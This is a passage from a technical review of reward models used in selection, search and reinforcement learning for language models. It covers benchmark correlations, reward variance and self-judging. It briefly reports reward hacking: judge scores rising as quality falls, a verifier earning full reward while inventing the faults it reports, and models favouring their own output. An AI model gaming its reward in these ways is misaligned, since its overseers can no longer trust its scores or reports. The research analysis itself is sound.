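| Choosing a finished solution | Which solution comes first | Grows with the logarithm of the number of samples | Accuracy levels off or falls with more samples | One score per solution; a mistake spoils one answer |
| Steering a search | Solutions that are still unfinished | Selection at every step | Good starts disappear; padded or very short solutions score well | One score per candidate per step; a mistake spoils one answer |
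| Making training data | The solutions it keeps | One selection per round, which later rounds compound | The fine-tuned model is weaker or its solutions less varied | One score per solution; mistakes enter the weights |
| Reinforcement learning | Differences among the policy model's current solutions | Hundreds or thousands of updates towards high scores | Reward rises while quality stalls, or nothing changes because the scores barely differ | A score for every solution in every update; mistakes enter the weights and spread |

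Choosing among finished solutions requires the least of a reward model, which only has to score the best solution highest and can rank the rest in any order. Search requires much more because it has to act on scores given early in a solution. Cinquin and colleagues found that PRM scores predicted the final answer less well ten steps before the end than near it.

Data filtering can discard doubtful cases, which is harder to do when a person is waiting for an answer. The Qwen team kept only the 40% of solutions on which two labelling methods agreed, and rStar-Math trained its reward model only on the highest- and lowest-scoring steps. But a strict filter probably also removes unusual and difficult solutions, and Qian and colleagues found that higher-scoring data can train a worse model.

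Reinforcement learning has two requirements that mostly don't apply to the other uses of reward models. The scores must differ enough among the policy model's solutions for it to learn from them, and they must stay accurate as those solutions change. PRIME's frozen reward model became less accurate as the solutions changed.

Optimization pressure can also build up without any change to the weights. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which one model repeatedly revised its text for another model to judge. The judge's scores kept rising while the real quality fell.

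The amount of scoring also differs. Best-of-64 needs 64 scores per problem, and a beam search with 64 candidates over ten steps needs about 640. PRIME's longest run, with 1,024 solutions in each of 592 steps, needed about 600,000 in total. Scoring at that volume makes slow reward models hard to use in training. In one comparison collected by Liu and colleagues, a generative reward model took five times as long per sample as a discriminative one. They suggest ranking all the candidates with a fast model and writing critiques only for the uncertain or top-ranked ones. For PRMs, producing the labels can take more compute than training the model. One team used 2,457 GPU-hours on tree search to produce its data and about 120 on training.

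### Benchmark scores and results in use

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark such as RewardBench, which tests whether the model prefers the better of two responses. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues that compared how reward models rank on RewardBench with how they rank in best-of-N. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from −0.4 to 0.4 for RewardBench and from 0 to 0.7 for RMB, Zhou and colleagues' own benchmark. For ProcessBench, which tests whether a PRM can find the first wrong step, the correlation with best-of-N was about 0.52.

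Liu and colleagues also ran their own test on MATH-500, using six PRMs with two 7-billion-parameter policy models in best-of-N, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search. PRMs with higher ProcessBench scores tended to do better. But Skywork-PRM-7B, which had only a moderate ProcessBench score, came first in four of the six combinations of policy model and search method, and the order of the PRMs changed with the policy model. Six PRMs are too few to measure a correlation well, but a developer who chose the one with the highest ProcessBench score would usually have missed the best PRM.

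The cases show some of the reasons why benchmark scores and best-of-N results can differ. A benchmark averages over solutions from other models, while best-of-N depends on the few top-scored solutions from one policy model. ProcessBench also gives credit for rejecting solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which best-of-N does not.

Scores on other benchmarks better predict how well a reward model chooses answers. In *RM-Bench* (2024), reward models with higher scores gave Tulu-2-13B larger best-of-N gains in both code and mathematics. Results are mixed for tasks with images. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that the scorer that chose best among 16 answers to hard visual questions did worst in its group on a recent reward benchmark.

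Benchmark scores predict training results less well than selection results. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), six reward models from the same family as the policy model scored between 59.9 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.4. Reward models from other families, or trained on different prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-N but worse when used to train policies. Scores on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for personal preferences in chat, had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with training results, and the two older benchmarks it was compared with had even lower correlations.

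*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies on three preference benchmarks differed by less than a point. Each supplied the reward for training the same policy model, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

The written judgements suggest that this may be because a model can reach the correct verdict for reasons that don't match the reference explanation. On one benchmark, this was true of 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. In the paper's example, someone's presentation has gone badly, and a reward model picks the kinder of two replies because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such judgements can learn to write bullet points.

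In Lai and colleagues' study, the reward models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policy's performance. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when a verdict counted as correct only if its reasons were also sound. These figures come from only about seven reward models, some of which the team had trained to give sound reasons. Gemini 3 Pro also both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the models' reasons matched them. Still, the result fits DeepSeek's experience that a verifier can earn full reward by giving the right score, even if it invents the faults it reports.

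### Accurate reward models that teach badly

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained T5 models, a family of older and smaller language models, to write long answers to factual questions, using separate reward models to score relevance, factuality and completeness. They compared versions of each reward model that had received different amounts of training. The accuracy of the relevance model, for instance, ranged from 49% to 69%. In all three tasks, the best policy came from a version in the middle of the range.

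The evidence for this is weak. Three other reward models judged the trained policies, with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%. The most accurate reward models used in training had reached 69%, 77% and 70%, so the judges were barely more accurate than those models. Nobody checked the answers by hand. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models cause overfitting, but they acknowledge that they tried only one dataset and one reward model design.

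Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a better explanation of how an accurate reward model can fail. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Learning also depends on how far apart they are, which the reward variance measures:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[(R(p,\tau) - \bar R)^2\big],$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward of the policy model's solutions to problem $p$. If $V$ is small, the gradient that drives training is small too. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, averaged over the training problems. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer.

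The following example has two reward models and a policy model that solves a problem 30% of the time. The flat reward model gives every correct solution 0.91 and every ordinary wrong one 0.90, so it always ranks a correct solution above a wrong one. It gives unreadable text 0, but the policy model doesn't write any. The sharp reward model gives correct solutions 1 and wrong ones 0, except for a fixed fifth of each, where it gives the opposite score. Each update multiplies the probability of a solution by $e^r$, where $r$ is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

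| Updates | Accuracy with the flat reward model | Accuracy with the sharp reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 31.1% | 62.6% |
| 10 | 32.1% | 63.2% |
| 100 | 53.8% | 63.2% |
| 200 | 76.0% | 63.2% |
| 500 | 98.5% | 63.2% |

The variance is 0.00002 for the flat reward model and 0.24 for the sharp one. After 100 updates, the policy trained with the sharp model is better, despite that model's errors. The policy trained with the flat model overtakes it after about 140 updates, because the sharp model's errors limit accuracy. In best-of-16, the flat model reaches 99.7% and the sharp one 63%, because selection uses only the order of the scores. Which reward model is better therefore depends on how it is used and how long training lasts.

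Razin and colleagues' experiments follow the same pattern. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on general instructions and used a large reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. Five learned reward models ranked Pythia's own answers with 59% to 66% accuracy, and their reward variances were between 0.31 and 0.63. A sixth reward model kept the true ranking but had scores closer together, which lowered its variance to 0.11. Training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. For about the first two epochs (passes through the training prompts), training with a learned reward model even raised the true reward faster than training with the true reward itself, whose variance was 0.26. In longer runs with a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

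After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from six reward models, one of which was deliberately made to give similar scores to different outputs. High variance alone does not make a reward model a good choice. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also changed with the policy model.

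Reward variance explains only part of the accuracy paradox. In Chen and colleagues' results for their smallest policy model, the reward model that trained the best policy gave more varied rewards than the most accurate reward model when scoring relevance and completeness, but less varied rewards when scoring factuality.

### Stretching the scores

GRPO already stretches flat scores when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90 become advantages of 1.73 and −0.58, the same as if a checker had given one solution 1 and the other three 0. This works as long as the 0.01 difference is reliable. If each score also had a random error of about 0.02, the flat model would rank a correct solution above a wrong one only 64% of the time, and the division would turn that noise into full-sized updates.

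*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes this problem in image generators. Common reward models give nearly equal scores to images made from the same request, so training optimizes for tiny differences, and image quality falls as the score rises. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that an extreme score can produce a disproportionately large advantage. *GOPO* (2026) limits this effect by replacing the scores in each group with evenly spaced ranks. But ranks also magnify small differences, so they help only if the order is right.

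Rubric rewards can unintentionally reduce the differences between answers' scores. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a weighted average of the scores from several groups of criteria varies less than the scores from any one group, unless the groups are perfectly correlated. An exact checker can also give nearly all answers the same score on problems that the policy model almost always or almost never solves.

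### What later work says about the paradox

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest check so far in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained each of four small language models with 13 reward models, again on general instructions and with another reward model's scores treated as the truth. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. This supports the claim that accuracy is a poor guide but does not show that moderate accuracy is best.

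The theory classifies reward errors by their effect on training. An error on an answer that the policy model rarely writes has little effect at first, though this guarantee weakens as training continues. Underrating a bad answer is usually harmless too, and underrating a mediocre one can even help. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 but is rare, a common answer has 0.8, and everything else has −1. Training on the true rewards first makes the common answer dominant and can then stall there for a very long time. If the reward model mistakenly gives the common answer −1 as well, probability moves directly to the best answer.

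An adjusted accuracy based on this idea does not count a wrong ranking as an error when all the worse answers still score below the policy model's average. It usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

The same theory bears on partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. In some cases where the model started out much better at one of them, it learned only that one when each earned a reward of 0.5, but learned both when the reward required following both. By contrast, Clay and colleagues found that partial credit helps on tasks a model almost never solves, where it is the only signal. One solution is to start with partial credit and later reward only full correctness, which Shang and colleagues report has worked in another study.

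Accuracy still matters. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) analyses GRPO with rewards from a learned model that predicts the results of research experiments. Its upper bound on the remaining shortfall has three parts: one shrinks with training, one depends on noise, and one grows with the square of the reward's bias. Smaller update steps reduce the noise part, but neither smaller steps nor longer training reduces the bias part.

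### Whether step scores add information

Researchers disagree about whether a PRM can learn anything from step labels that it could not learn from final answers. Cui and colleagues derived useful token rewards from final answers alone, and *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found no further gain from adding step labels. Liu and colleagues cite a supporting theorem by Jia and colleagues, which holds that learning from outcomes can be as statistically efficient as learning from steps, provided that the training solutions are varied enough. Step rewards can also be a poor use of compute. In Singh and colleagues' work, training with sampled rewards scored 14.9 points lower than ordinary GRPO at equal tokens. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, favour ORMs for tasks that can be solved in many ways, because ORMs are easier to build and generalise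 better.

The best evidence for step scores is still Lightman and colleagues' comparison on identical solutions, in which step labels trained a better selector than whole-solution labels at every dataset size. PROF, which uses step scores to filter solutions before GRPO, kept its lead when its developers accounted for the extra compute. Uesato and colleagues found the two kinds of reward model nearly tied, but Liu and colleagues point out that the PRM's choices contained fewer wrong steps, 3.5% against 4.4%.

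Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. If only final answers count, step labels can save samples or compute, but they may add no information that a learner could not eventually infer from outcomes. That trade-off has to be tested, and in reinforcement learning the savings have usually not justified using step labels so far. If the reasoning must also be sound, checking outcomes is not enough, because a solution whose errors cancel out still counts as correct.

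A reward model can judge reasoning without scoring each step separately. DeepSeek's verifier, for example, examines a whole proof and gives it one score. Step scores are needed mainly to steer a search or locate an error.

### Whether the policy model can judge itself

Feng and colleagues found that reasoning models not specially trained as judges located errors better than the best of the trained PRMs they tested. Liu and colleagues report that when strong reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 ranked their own solutions, final accuracy was at least 3.3% higher than with external PRMs. PRMs trained on short, tidy solutions also seem to handle the policy model's style poorly, whereas a self-judge produces that style itself. At test time, DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a single model to write proofs and check them.

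Models that are better at solving problems also tend to be better at judging solutions, but judging is partly a separate skill that training can improve. Liu and colleagues asked ten models to solve competition mathematics and programming problems and then to judge solutions. OpenAI's o3 solved 85% of the problems and judged 87% of the mathematics solutions correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B solved 6% and judged 60% correctly. But GPT-4o, which solved only 18%, judged 75% correctly, while a distilled 70-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 61% and judged 71% correctly. Kong and colleagues trained a weak prover to judge proofs better than GPT-5.5, at least on their small test.

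The main argument for a separate judge is that a model tends to miss its own mistakes. QwQ-32B accepted most of its own wrong solutions to one competition problem, and in Liu's jury experiment, models from different developers shared fewer errors than samples from one model. Pan and colleagues add that models used as judges favour their own output. Pan and colleagues treat self-reward as a complement to learned reward models and rule-based checkers, and the cases support that view more than they support replacing either with self-reward.

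A judge needs to be more independent of the model it scores in training than at test time. A blind spot they share affects only one answer at test time, but training rewards the resulting error, so the model learns to repeat it on other problems. DeepSeek guarded against this with a verifier trained on expert labels, and PURE did so with known answers for a tenth of its problems.
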